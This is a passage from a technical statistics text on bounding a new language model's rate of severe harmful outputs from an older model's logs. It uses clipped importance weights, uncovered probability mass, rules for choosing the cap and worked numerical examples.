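3. Subtracting it from 1 gives (1 − the average of w̄) + the average of w̄h.

The last term is the clipped harm estimate. The term in brackets has an expected value of 1 minus the expected clipped weight, which is the uncovered mass. The safe-output method therefore gives, on average, the clipped harm estimate plus the uncovered mass. This identity holds for both capping and zeroing, and it doesn't require full support.

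Bottou and colleagues derive the same upper limit for zeroing in a different way. They split the true average into the parts below and above the cap, then assume that every output above the cap has the highest possible score. A harm label is at most 1, so the part above the cap can contribute no more than the uncovered mass.

The clipped harm estimate therefore treats the whole uncovered mass as harmless, and the safe-output method treats it all as harmful. The expected values for the example are:

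| | Clipped harm estimate | Uncovered mass | 1 − clipped safe-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.000078 | 0.0005 | 0.000578 |
| Capping at 20 | 0.000048 | 0.0008 | 0.000848 |
| Zeroing at 20 | 0.000028 | 0.001 | 0.001028 |

The true rate of 0.000178 lies between the first and last columns in every row. With zeroing, the safe-output method overstates the harm nearly sixfold. The excess of 0.00085 is the harmless part of classes C and D.

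With the same cap, capping always gives an expected range at least as narrow as zeroing does, because a capped weight is never smaller than the corresponding zeroed weight. However, the uncovered mass is easier to interpret under zeroing. It is the target policy's probability of producing an output in the unexplored region, a definite set that an evaluator can study separately. Under capping, the uncovered mass also includes a fraction of the probability of outputs that the estimate partly counts.

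The direction of the error is guaranteed only on average. In the example with zeroing, the safe-output method has a standard error of about 0.00075, and its estimate falls below the true harm rate in roughly one log in eight. Almost all of this variation comes from the average weight, which changes with the number of class B records in the log, rather than from the harm labels. In about 8% of logs, the average weight is high enough to make the estimated harm rate negative, which London and Sandler note can also happen with their version. A reliable upper limit therefore needs a margin for sampling error in both the uncovered mass and the clipped harm.

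The repair also requires unnormalised weights. Self-normalised estimates of the harmful and safe shares add up to 1, so subtracting the estimated safe share from 1 only returns the original harm estimate.

### When harmful outputs have high weights

Clipping removes little harm if harmful outputs mostly have low weights, and a great deal if they have high ones. Part of the answer follows from how much more harmful the new model is than the old one. For each harmful output, p(y) / w(y) equals q(y). Adding this up over all harmful outputs gives an exact relation, provided the new model can still produce every harmful output that the old one could:

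average of 1/w over the target policy's harmful outputs = logging policy's harm rate / target policy's harm rate

Outputs that the logging policy cannot produce count as 0 in the average of 1/w. In the example, this average is 0.00002 / 0.000178, or about 0.11. If the new model is much more harmful than the old one, the average must be small, so many of the new model's harmful outputs have high weights. Clipping therefore tends to remove the most harm from the estimate when the new model has become much worse, which is when the evaluator most needs to know about that harm.

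When a model acquires a new harmful behaviour, the resulting outputs get very high weights. Suppose a new model has learned to write working attack code for a particular system. The old model lacked this ability, so it would have produced that code with a tiny probability, if at all. The new model produces it far more often, which gives the code a very high weight.

This argument follows from the definition of the weight, and it is not evidence of how often such changes occur. Gilotte and colleagues make a similar argument about recommendations. They expect a new policy to perform well on the actions it newly favours, because a company usually designs it to improve on the old one. Clipping discards the rewards from those actions, and they consider it unrealistic to assume that these rewards are small.

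In simulation problems, by contrast, Ionides argues that extreme weights should typically go with small values of the quantity of interest if the sampling distribution is reasonable. A statistician running a simulation can choose the sampling distribution with this in mind, but an evaluator with an old log has to use the old model's probabilities, which were fixed before anyone asked about the new model's harm.

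Successful safety training can produce the favourable pattern that Ionides describes. Suppose that, for one kind of request, the old model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and a particular short refusal 0.1% of the time. The new model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and that refusal 50% of the time. The refusal then has a weight of 500. If training reduced the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.05.

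Setting weights of 20 or more to zero then removes half of the new model's probability but none of its harm. If no other output has a weight that high, the clipped harm estimate has the correct expected value of 0.1%, while the safe-output method gives 50.1%.

With 200,000 such requests, the log would contain about 200 of these refusals, and their labels would show that the discarded outputs were harmless. If the old model had given the refusal only once in a billion answers, the log would almost certainly contain none. The records would then look the same whether the missing half of the new model's outputs were refusals or severely harmful answers.

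## Choosing the cap

A higher cap brings more of the target policy's harm into the estimate, but it also widens the sampling interval, because the guaranteed limits on explored harm grow roughly in proportion to R. The table shows both effects for the example log under zeroing. The last column is the 95% upper limit on explored harm when no record is harmful.

| Cap | Expected counted harm | Uncovered mass | Bernstein range term | 3R/n |
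|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000028 | 0.001 | 0.00013 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000028 | 0.001 | 0.00086 | 0.0003 |
| 60 | 0.000078 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.0009 |

Raising the cap from 20 to 60 adds class C to the covered outputs. The expected counted harm rises to 0.000078, which is all the harm detectable from this log, and the uncovered mass halves to 0.0005, all of it in class D. The range term triples to about 14 times the true harm rate.

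An upper limit on the whole harm rate must add the uncovered mass to the limit on explored harm, so the best cap for this purpose is the one that gives the lowest sum. The sum is about 0.0012 for a cap of 3, 0.0019 for a cap of 20 and 0.0035 for a cap of 60. These figures use expected values and the empirical Bernstein limit, and they ignore sampling error in the uncovered mass. A cap of 60 gives a lower sum than a cap of 3 only once the log has about 1.4 million records.

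A cap of 20 is a poor choice for this log because raising the cap from 3 to 20 widens the interval without counting any more harm, but the evaluator cannot tell this from the log alone.

### Rules for setting the cap

Ionides proposed truncation to reduce the mean squared error and make the estimate less sensitive to the choice of sampling distribution. His rule sets the cap at √n times the average weight, so the cap rises as the log grows. For the example log, the cap is about 447, which is higher than any recorded weight, so the rule clips nothing. The range term is 0.019.

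Other caps grow much more slowly. In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) study a program that updates its policy after every decision. In their most favourable case, the cap after t decisions is 2 + ln t, which is about 14 at 200,000 decisions and would not reach 50 until about 7 × 10²⁰ decisions. They can use such a low cap because they assume that the weights vary less and less as the policy approaches the best one available. An evaluator with a fixed log from an old model has no reason to assume this.

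Bottou and colleagues set the cap R equal to the fifth-largest weight in the log and report very consistent results. They tested their method on 22 million search result pages by estimating the effect of lowering the score an advertisement needs for a prominent position. The estimates closely matched measurements from a second group of pages where the required score was about 18% lower.

Under zeroing, if no weights tie, the fifth-largest rule discards exactly the five records with the largest weights. Losing five pages out of 22 million hardly affects an average number of clicks. In the example, 95% of logs contain at most four class C records. In those logs, the rule discards every class C record and a few from class B, and the cap is about 2.

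An evaluator can also choose the cap on one part of the log and calculate the interval on the rest. For rewards, the natural choice is the cap that gives the highest lower limit. For harm, choosing the cap with the lowest upper limit on clipped harm would push the cap towards zero, where the estimate is zero regardless of the true harm rate. The evaluator therefore has to add the uncovered mass to each upper limit before comparing caps. Harm labels from the part of the log used to choose the cap would also help little, because a tenth of the example log contains no harmful record about two thirds of the time.

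Some rules base the cap on a divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ. *Identifying Best Interventions through Online Importance Sampling* (Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2017) sets weights above 2 ln(2/ε) × M to zero. M simplifies to the natural logarithm of the average of eʷ under the target policy, where w is the weight. A smaller tolerance ε raises the cap, which reduces bias but increases variance.

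In the example, M is about 42, and ε = 0.05 gives a cap of about 313. Class C accounts for nearly all of M, but about one log in seven contains no class C record. Estimating M from such a log would give about 1.2, and a cap of 9. The theory also assumes that both policies can produce the same outputs. Class D violates this assumption and would make M infinite.

Sen and colleagues developed their rule to find the option with the highest average outcome. In their experiments, the best option beat the next best by at least 0.01, which is over 50 times the harm rate in the example. *Contextual Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (Sen, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2018) uses the same kind of clipping for the same purpose and adjusts the threshold as data arrive.

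A simpler divergence is the average of w² under the logging policy. Metelli and colleagues give a cap of order √(n × average of w² / ln(1/δ)). With this cap, the estimate's error has light tails, unlike the plain estimator's. For classes A, B and C the average of w² is 1.13, so at δ = 0.05 the cap is about 275.

The table compares the caps for the example log under zeroing. The last row assumes that the weights in class B differ slightly, so that they do not tie.

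| Rule | Cap | Expected counted harm | Bernstein range term |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n times the average weight | 447 | 0.000078 | 0.019 |
| 2 ln(2/ε) × M, with ε = 0.05 | 313 | 0.000078 | 0.013 |
| Based on the average of w² | 275 | 0.000078 | 0.012 |
| 2 + ln n | 14 | 0.000028 | 0.0006 |
| Fifth-largest weight | 2 | 0.000028 | 0.00009 |

With the three highest caps, the estimate counts all the harm the log can reveal, but the range terms are 60 to 110 times the true harm rate. The two lowest caps give narrower intervals but leave out class C.

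### Why the usual criteria fail for rare harm

Minimising the mean squared error tends to discard the heavily weighted harm that an evaluator most needs to find. Consider a class of outputs with weight w, logging probability q and harm rate s within the class, and suppose it contains the only harm that clipping might remove:

1. Zeroing the class lowers the expected estimate by wqs, which adds (wqs)² to the mean squared error.
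2. Keeping the class adds about w²qs/n to the variance, and so to the mean squared error.
3. The first quantity divided by the second is nqs, the number of harmful records that the log should contain from this class.

Zeroing therefore gives the lower error whenever the log is expected to contain fewer than one harmful record from the class, and for class C the expected number is 0.2. Without class D, the criterion would favour dropping class C, even though it holds 64% of the harm detectable from the log.

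With class D included, the criterion differs little between caps. Under capping, the root mean squared error is lowest (0.000138) at a cap of 25, but it stays below 0.000152 for every cap from 2 to 50. Over that range, the expected harm estimate rises from 0.00003 to 0.000078. Mean squared error also penalises an underestimate no more than an overestimate of the same size. Metelli and colleagues consider it a weak measure when the weights are heavy-tailed, particularly if someone will base a decision on the estimate, and prefer bounds that hold with high probability.

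Bounds on the clipping bias have a different fault in that they do not depend on the harm rate. Every output in the unexplored region has w/R of at least 1, so the target policy's probability of that region is at most the average of w², divided by R. Metelli and colleagues give a bias bound of this order for capping. With R = 20, the bound is 0.057, while capping removes only 0.00003 of class C's harm.

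The bound would still be 0.057 even if the model caused severe harm only once in a billion outputs. About 98% of the average of w² comes from classes A and B, where the policies differ in ways that have little to do with severe harm. The bound assumes full support, so it also doesn't cover class D.

The evaluator can choose a more suitable cap by starting from the harm rate that would affect the decision. If the limit on explored harm must be at most t when none of the n records is harmful, the cap can be at most nt/3. For t = 0.0001 and 200,000 records, this is about 6.7. A cap of 60 would require 1.8 million records. Even at the highest permissible cap, the uncovered mass may be too large for the decision.

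### The share of clipped records

A low share of records above the cap does not show that the bias from clipping is small, although evaluators sometimes treat it as reassuring. The share estimates how often the logging policy produces outputs in the unexplored region, whereas the bias depends on how often the target policy produces outputs there and how harmful they are. In the example, only about one record in 100,000 has a weight above 20, yet 84% of the target policy's harm lies in that region.

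Even a low clipping rate can imply a large unexplored region. Every output in that region is at least R times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy, so the target policy's probability of the region is at least R times the logging policy's. The clipping rate gives no upper limit on the target policy's probability, because some outputs may be far more than R times as likely under the target policy, and others may be impossible under the logging policy. In the example, the minimum is 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002, and the actual probability is 0.001.

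In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used a small log of seven students' conversations with a language-model health coach. They compared policies for when the coach should call a tool, such as web search, and whether it should reply concisely or in detail. They capped weights at 50 and reported a clipping rate of at most 0.29%, which they took as a sign that few weights were extreme.

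The log had 350 turns, so 0.29% is about one turn. If the logging policy's true rate of entering the region above the cap is also 0.29%, that region holds at least 50 × 0.29%, or 14%, of the target policy's probability. One turn is far too few to establish the rate, and capping keeps part of each clipped weight, but the 0.29% figure is still compatible with a serious lack of coverage.

The weights are uncertain because Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the logging probabilities with classifiers. For tool choices, the classifier's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. Errors this large can move a turn's weight across the cap.

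Ozolcer and Bae studied average ratings and tool success rather than rare harm, and they acknowledge that the sample limits their conclusions. They also found that always using a tool scored highest overall, but for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it scored worse than never using one. Similarly, most of the clipping can occur in a small group of users or prompts, which a clipping rate for the whole log would not show.

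### Smooth alternatives to clipping

Some methods shrink large weights gradually instead of capping them. This helps when a program searches for a better policy through small adjustments, because a hard cap creates a kink in the estimate. For estimating harm, the important property is how much of each large weight the method keeps.

Metelli and colleagues compare several of these methods:

- *Implicit exploration* adds a constant to the logging probability, as Gabbianelli and colleagues do. Its bias depends on the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for language models.
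- *Optimistic shrinkage* replaces w by τw / (w² + τ), where the evaluator chooses τ. The result peaks at √τ / 2 and then falls, so sufficiently large weights count for almost nothing.
- *The power-mean correction*, which they propose, replaces w by w / (1 − λ + λw) in its simplest form. The result rises towards 1/λ but never exceeds it.
- *Logarithmic smoothing* acts on the weight and the score together. If the evaluator codes each harmful output as a loss, a harmful record of weight w contributes ln(1 + λw) / λ to the harm total. This keeps rising with w, so it has no maximum.

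The next table shows how much a harmful record contributes under each method. τ and λ are set so that optimistic shrinkage and the power-mean correction have the same maximum as capping, which is 20. Logarithmic smoothing uses the same λ as the power-mean correction.

| Method | w = 2 | w = 50 | w = 1,000 | Expected harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping at 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.000048 |
| Optimistic shrinkage, τ = 1,600 | 2.0 | 19.5 | 1.6 | 0.000047 |
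| Power-mean correction, λ = 0.05 | 1.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 0.000042 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.05 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 78.6 | 0.000052 |

All four estimates are less than a third of the true harm rate of 0.000178. Optimistic shrinkage is especially unsuitable for detecting new harmful behaviour, because a harmful output with weight 1,000 adds less to the estimate than one with weight 2. Logarithmic smoothing keeps the most harm here, but its smoothed weights have no maximum, so it can't be used with intervals that require one.

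These methods have advantages for ordinary averages. In one simulation by Metelli and colleagues, the quantity of interest ranged from −100 to 100. With 1,000 samples, the average absolute error was 5.8 for the plain estimator, 4.2 for capping and 2.1 for the power-mean correction with λ chosen from the data. None of their tests involved an outcome as rare as one in several thousand.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the fitted curve. A large value of the curve's shape parameter, k̂, indicates that the weights are too heavy-tailed for a reliable estimate. k̂ is more informative than a clipping rate because it reflects the size of the extreme weights as well as their number.

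However, neither the smoothing nor k̂ depends on the harm labels. If both class C records in a log are harmless, they add nothing to the harm estimate, even after their weights are smoothed. Evaluators could calculate k̂ for the weighted harm labels instead, but four non-zero values are too few to fit a curve. Like the other methods, Pareto smoothing provides no information about class D.

### When the cap depends on the data

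The guarantees for explored harm assume that the evaluator chose R without looking at the data. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that taking R from the fifth-largest weight is "a slight abuse" for this reason. The effect is probably small in a log of millions of common outcomes, but it can be large when one record contributes most of the estimate.

The earlier log has one harmful record from class C and four from classes A and B. After seeing the grades, an evaluator might decide that a weight of 50 is unreasonable and lower the cap from 60 to 20, which would remove 90% of the recorded harm. If the class C record had been harmless, the same evaluator might have kept the higher cap and reported class C as explored. Any harmful record whose weight exceeds the cap therefore deserves a separate mention, because it proves that the target policy can cause harm in the unexplored region.

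The stated confidence level also does not hold when an evaluator calculates intervals for several caps and reports the most favourable one. Each 95% upper limit may be too low in up to 5% of logs, and a limit that is too low is more likely to be the one reported. With ten caps, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 50%.

This figure comes from Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. It holds even when all the limits use the same records. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) uses it to correct a published error bound for k repeated tests from 2δ to kδ. Thomas notes that nobody had shown whether the slightly smaller bound for independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, also applies when the tests share data.

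An evaluator who wants to choose the cap after seeing the results can fix a short list of caps in advance and divide the permitted error probability among them. With caps of 3, 20 and 60, each limit would use δ = 0.05/3. All three limits then hold simultaneously with at least 95% probability, so the evaluator can report whichever gives the lowest total after adding the uncovered mass. The margins for sampling error in the uncovered mass need the same kind of correction.

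This flexibility raises the limit on explored harm modestly. When no record is harmful, the limit rises from 3.0R/n for a single cap to 4.1R/n for three caps and 5.3R/n for ten. With ten caps that double from 2 to 1,024, every cap in the table of rules would be within a factor of two of one of them.

Holding out a tenth of the log to choose the cap widens the limit less, by only 11%. The evaluator does not need to grade the held-out records if they choose the cap that minimises 3R/n plus the uncovered mass, because that calculation uses only the weights. In the example, though, 82% of held-out samples of this size would contain no class C record. From such a sample, the evaluator could not tell that a cap of 60 covers more of the target policy's outputs than a cap of 3.

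## Bounding unexplored harm from the log alone

An upper limit on the overall harm rate has to cover unexplored outputs as well as explored ones. The evaluator can estimate the total probability of the unexplored outputs from the log, but not how harmful they are, so the limit has to count them all as harmful.

### Three gaps in a log

Harmful outputs can be missing from a log for three reasons. Some are *rare outputs*, such as those in class C, which the old model can produce but seldom does. When a class C record appears in the log, the evaluator can see from its weight of 50 that the new model produces such outputs far more often than the old one.

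Others are *impossible outputs*, to which the old model gives zero probability. These make up class D. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that zero probabilities are common in practice because systems often enforce eligibility rules or safety constraints. For example, clinical guidelines may rule out a treatment for certain patients, and an advertising system may show some advertisements only when set criteria are met.

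A log can also lack requests that the new model's users will make but the old model's users never would have. These are *absent prompts*. Suppose the new model comes with a coding tool, and 5% of its prompts ask it to find flaws in software, which nobody asked the old model to do. If 5% of the answers to these prompts are severely harmful, they add 0.0025 to the harm rate, about 14 times the example's true rate. Prompts that the log misses only by chance don't count as absent, because ordinary sampling error covers them.

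*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) separates rare actions from impossible ones in the same way. Actions that the old system rarely takes make the estimate imprecise for a log of a given size, but the contribution of an action it never takes cannot be determined from a log of any size without further assumptions.

| Gap | Example | Individual weights | Average unclipped weight |
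|---|---|---|---|
| Rare outputs | Class C | A weight of 50, in the 86% of logs with a class C record | Unchanged on average |
| Impossible outputs | Class D | No sign | 0.0005 lower on average |
| Absent prompts | Requests to find software flaws | No sign | Unchanged |

The average weight detects impossible outputs because, for any prompt, the expected weight equals the target policy's probability of the outputs that the logging policy can produce. Sachdeva and colleagues call the rest of the target policy's probability the *support divergence* and prove that it and the expected average weight add up to 1. In the example, the support divergence is 0.0005 and the expected average weight is 0.9995.

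Their theorem assumes that the prompts come from the same distribution as those in the log. Prompts missing from the log don't affect the average weight, because the weights for every recorded prompt stay the same. With the software requests included, the example's harm rate would be about 0.0027. The evaluator could not detect this from the weights, so all the limits that follow apply only to the log's distribution of prompts.

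In experiments where Sachdeva and colleagues set logging probabilities below 0.01 to zero, the average weight plus the support divergence approached 1 as the log grew. Their guarantee for a finite log is much weaker. It depends on the smallest non-zero logging probability, whose reciprocal limits the weights. With a minimum probability of 0.01 and 200,000 records, the guarantee determines the support divergence only to within about 0.3 at 95% confidence. The smallest probability of a complete language-model answer is far below 0.01, so the guarantee is useless there. Clipping avoids this problem by capping the weights at R.

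### Why Good-Turing estimates do not measure the gap

The Good-Turing estimator is a standard way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. It divides the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample size. According to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), the result estimates the probability that the next observation from the same source will be of a new type.

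*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version that counts only "interesting" types, and an evaluator could define these as harmful outputs. If the four harmful records in a typical log all have different texts, this version gives 4 / 200,000, or 0.00002. This estimates how often the old model would produce a harmful text not yet in the log, and it doesn't use the new model's probabilities.

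The Good-Turing estimate can therefore be too low or too high as a measure of the new model's uncovered mass. If the evaluator treats each class as a type, a long enough log will contain many examples of every class the old model can produce. The estimate is then zero, although class D still holds 0.0005 of the new model's probability. If the evaluator instead treats each distinct text as a type, almost every long answer appears only once and the estimate is close to 1, even if the two models are identical and nothing is uncovered. Multiplying each once-seen type by its weight would bring in the new model's probabilities, but class D, which never appears in the log, would still contribute nothing.

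The missing probability is hard to estimate precisely, even under the model that produced the log. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a theorem that, for a log of n records, the missing probability has at most an e^(−ε²n) chance of exceeding its expected value by ε or more. With 200,000 records, setting this limit to 5% gives an ε of about 0.004, more than 20 times the example's true harm rate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator of the missing probability can achieve a small relative error for every distribution.

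### Splitting the harm rate at the cap

Bottou and colleagues obtain the upper limit by splitting the harm rate at the cap. With zeroing, the steps are:

1. The harm rate is the sum of p(y) × h(y) over the explored region, where the weight is below R, plus the same sum over the unexplored region.
2. The first sum is the explored harm, and the clipped harm estimate is an unbiased estimate of it.
3. The second sum lies between 0 and the uncovered mass, because h(y) is at least 0 and at most 1.
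4. The average clipped weight in the log estimates the target policy's probability of the explored region, so 1 minus that average estimates the uncovered mass.

The same argument works for capping, where the remainder for an output above the cap is (p(y) − R × q(y)) × h(y) instead of p(y) × h(y).

For the example with R = 20, this gives the same limits as counting safe outputs, which are 0.00103 with zeroing and 0.00085 with capping. Both limits are calculated as if every uncovered output were harmful, and an evaluator could reach them only with unlimited records.

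For impossible outputs, no analysis of the log can improve on this worst case. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that, if nothing links the effects of untried actions to those of tried ones, two systems can produce identical data and still differ in their true values. In the example, the harm rate would be 0.000078 if all of class D were harmless and 0.000578 if all of it were harmful. Both cases give the same distribution of logs, so any method that reports a narrower range must rely on an assumption or on other data.

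Comparing two new models can sometimes avoid the problem. In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper on how AI agents choose tools, Li (2026) points out that unsupported actions cancel out of the difference between two policies that treat them identically. It can then be possible to tell from the log which policy is better without knowing how good either one is. Li built a policy with this property in five test runs, but the margins for sampling error were too wide to confirm an improvement.

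Li's agents choose from a fixed list of possible tool calls, so an evaluator can easily check where two policies agree. With language models, an evaluator can calculate the probability of any given text under both the old and new models, but has no list of the texts that the old model could not produce.

### The inner and outer intervals

Both terms of the bound are averages over the log, so both have sampling error. Let ε be the margin of error for the clipped harm estimate and ξ the margin for the average clipped weight. Bottou and colleagues report two intervals:

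- The *outer* interval is the clipped harm estimate plus or minus ε. It expresses sampling error, and corresponds to the sampling interval for explored harm.
- The *inner* interval runs from the explored harm up to the explored harm plus (1 − the average clipped weight + ξ). It expresses lack of exploration, and its width is the unexplored-region bound.

The names refer to their charts, in which a shaded band for the inner interval lies inside the curves that mark the full range. Putting the two together gives:

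clipped estimate − ε ≤ harm rate ≤ clipped estimate + (1 − average clipped weight) + ξ + ε

If each interval holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the combined interval holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Combining two 95% intervals therefore guarantees only 90% confidence. With the empirical Bernstein bound, the confidence level is 1 − 3δ, because the evaluator applies the theorem once for each side of the outer interval and once for the average weight. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can leave out the lower side, which raises the confidence level to 1 − 2δ.

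The table shows a 95% upper limit calculated this way for the example, with weights above 20 set to zero and δ = 0.025 for each part. The log has two harmful records in class A and two in class B, and its average clipped weight is exactly 0.999.

| | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped harm estimate | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Margin for explored harm (ε) | 0.00003 | 0.0011 |
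| Estimated uncovered mass | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Margin for uncovered mass (ξ) | 0.0015 | 0.0032 |
| Upper limit on the harm rate | 0.0025 | 0.0053 |

The guaranteed limit is 30 times the true harm rate. An evaluator could reduce it to 0.0039 by applying the theorem once, at δ = 0.05, to the weighted safe labels. However, this would combine the two kinds of uncertainty into a single number.

In both columns, ξ is the largest component. The one-sided methods that tighten the limit on explored harm guard only against estimates that are too low, but for the uncovered mass, the dangerous error is an average weight that is too high. A few records with weights near the cap can cause this error, so the evaluator has to allow for the heavy tail.

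### The Bing experiment

In their test on Bing, Bottou and colleagues varied the reserves, the minimum scores that advertisements need for a prominent position. For five weeks, they multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1 and σ = 0.3, so about 95% of the multipliers were between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million result pages.

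From this single log, they estimated what the number of prominent advertisements per page, the number of clicks and the revenue would have been if all the reserves had been higher or lower by a given percentage. The inner intervals widened sharply once the hypothetical reserves left the range that the randomisation had explored. The revenue estimates had more sampling error than the others because a few very competitive searches command high prices.

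The sharp growth comes from the shape of the distribution. With a fixed cap of 20, the uncovered mass would be about 0.00001 for reserves 18% lower, 0.03 for reserves 30% lower and 0.44 for reserves half as high. Bottou and colleagues used the fifth-largest weight as their cap, so their values would differ. They also narrowed the inner intervals by giving a weight of 1 to pages with no eligible advertisements, because changing the reserves could not have affected those pages.

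A comparison with a separate group of pages without randomisation showed that randomising the reserves slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

The estimates closely matched the group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, which is good evidence that reweighting works where the old and new systems overlap. But an 18% reduction is well inside the explored range, so the check did not test the upper limit where much of the probability is not covered.

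### The noise floor

When weights above 20 are set to zero, the estimated uncovered mass has a standard error of about 0.00075, the same as the safe-output estimate. This error is 27 times the explored harm rate and four times the total true harm rate.

This noise comes from ordinary outputs in classes A and B, so it remains even when overlap is good. If the new model could produce only outputs from these classes, in nearly the same proportions as now, the uncovered mass would be zero. Its 95% upper limit would still typically be about 0.0012, even by the normal approximation, because the evaluator could not rule out a small uncovered mass.

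This sampling error sets a noise floor below which the log-only upper limit will not usually fall. Even with almost perfect overlap, where the effective sample size is 99% of the number of records, the standard error would be about 0.0002 with 200,000 records. The log would need about 140 million records to reduce the example's standard error to the explored harm rate.

Even the Bing log would have been too small for this purpose. With reserves 18% lower, the average weight over 22 million pages has a standard error of about 0.00016, which is close to the example's harm rate. An error of that size is negligible when estimating clicks per page.

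The same noise weakens a common diagnostic. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking how far the average unclipped weight is from 1, along with the effective sample size and the confidence interval. In its example, all three indicated a problem when the new policy was too far from the old one. In our example log, the expected average is 0.9995. The 0.0005 shortfall from class D is smaller than the standard error of 0.0008, so the log would usually pass the check even though it misses 56% of the harm.

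Bottou and colleagues mention that the upper limit on the uncovered mass can occasionally be negative, even with its margin included. The true uncovered mass is never negative, so a negative limit means the interval has failed for that log. The evaluator should not replace the negative value with zero and report complete coverage.

### Why self-normalising hides lost support

The bound depends on how far the average clipped weight falls below 1. Self-normalised weights sum to 1 whatever the log contains, so with them the shortfall is always zero. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) notes an equivalent property: self-normalised estimates of the probabilities above and below a threshold always sum to 1.

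In the earlier example of successful safety training, half of the new model's answers were a short refusal with a weight of 500, and zeroing removed them. The average clipped weight is therefore about 0.5, which shows that half of the new model's outputs are unexplored. Self-normalising divides by this average, so it raises the harm estimate from the correct 0.1% to 0.2% and removes the only sign of the unexplored outputs.

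Bottou and colleagues warn that normalising by the sum of the weights gives erroneous results when the data leave parts of the problem poorly explored. Li's evaluation software marks a value as "not identified" when support is missing, and does not "silently renormalize". An evaluator can still report a self-normalised estimate, but should first calculate the uncovered mass from the original weights. If the log contains only normalised weights, the evaluator cannot recover the uncovered mass from them.

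The plain estimator, which leaves out the normalisation, is still biased because it gives every missing output a score of zero. Sachdeva and colleagues shifted all the rewards in one experiment from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The best actions stayed the same, but unsupported actions now looked best, and a program that learned from the estimates performed much worse. They also prove that such a program can choose a much worse policy than the best one even with unlimited data. A search for low harm estimates has the same flaw, because it treats missing outputs as harmless.

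### More records or different records

A wide outer interval means the log is too small, and Bottou and colleagues advise collecting more data in the same way. They interpret a wide inner interval as a sign that the logging policy did not explore enough of what the new system would do, in which case the remedy is to change how the data are collected.

The sampling interval can be narrow even when the combined interval is wide. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a log that contains only actions the target policy would never take. Every weight is zero, so the estimate and its variance are both zero, and the sampling interval is very narrow. But the average weight is also zero and the uncovered mass is 1, so the combined interval runs from 0 to 1.

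In the example, a log 100 times as large would reduce the upper limit from 0.0025 to about 0.0012 by the normal approximation. With a cap of 20, more records could not bring it below 0.00103. The larger log would also support a higher cap, and a cap of 60 would move class C into the explored region and lower the population limit to 0.00058. The remaining gap is class D, which the old model cannot produce.

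In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) observe that logged data alone generally cannot remove the bias from a large set of unsupported actions. Their algorithm tries those actions in the live system and uses the log for the rest. Li, Bi and Ding also add a limited number of trials, concentrated on actions that the new system takes often and the old log covers poorly.

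For rare harm, the width of the inner interval can mislead because the interval includes ξ. In the example, the interval is about 0.0025 wide by the normal approximation, and more than half of that is sampling error in the average weight. An evaluator who followed the usual advice might change the logging policy when a longer log was needed more urgently. Reporting the estimated uncovered mass and its margin separately is safer.

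Even then, small gaps are hard to distinguish from noise. The estimated uncovered mass of 0.001 is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. The expected estimate would be 1.96 standard errors above zero with about 430,000 records. With a cap of 60, which leaves only class D uncovered, reaching that level would take about 2.1 million.

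## Narrowing the bound with assumptions or fresh outputs

The log-only limit for the example counts the whole uncovered mass of 0.001 as harmful, although only 15% of it is. An evaluator can replace this worst case with a judgement about which prompts can lead to severe harm, an assumption that similar texts are similarly harmful, or the predictions of a fitted model, but cannot confirm any of these from the log. The evaluator can also run the new model and grade some of its outputs.

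### Limits by prompt

Some prompts leave almost no room for severe harm. A request to convert a recipe to metric units is one example. Bottou and colleagues use this kind of knowledge by letting the highest possible score depend on anything that the change of policy cannot affect. For a language model, that includes the prompt. The calculation is:

1. Before seeing any harm labels, the evaluator gives each prompt a limit M, which is 1 if severe harm is possible and 0 if it is not.
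2. For any prompt, the target policy's output probabilities add up to 1, so the uncovered mass for that prompt is 1 minus its expected clipped weight.
3. The unexplored harm for that prompt is at most M times its uncovered mass.
4. The average of M × (1 − w̄) over the log therefore estimates the most harm that the unexplored outputs could cause.

Suppose severe harm is possible on only 2% of the example's prompts, and these carry 40% of the uncovered mass. The bound falls from 0.001 to 0.0004. Its standard error falls by a larger proportion, from 0.00075 to about 0.00011, because records from the other 98% of prompts now contribute zero. The 0.00011 figure assumes the weights vary about as much on the risky prompts as elsewhere. The upper limit on the whole harm rate drops from 0.0025 to 0.0007 by the normal approximation.

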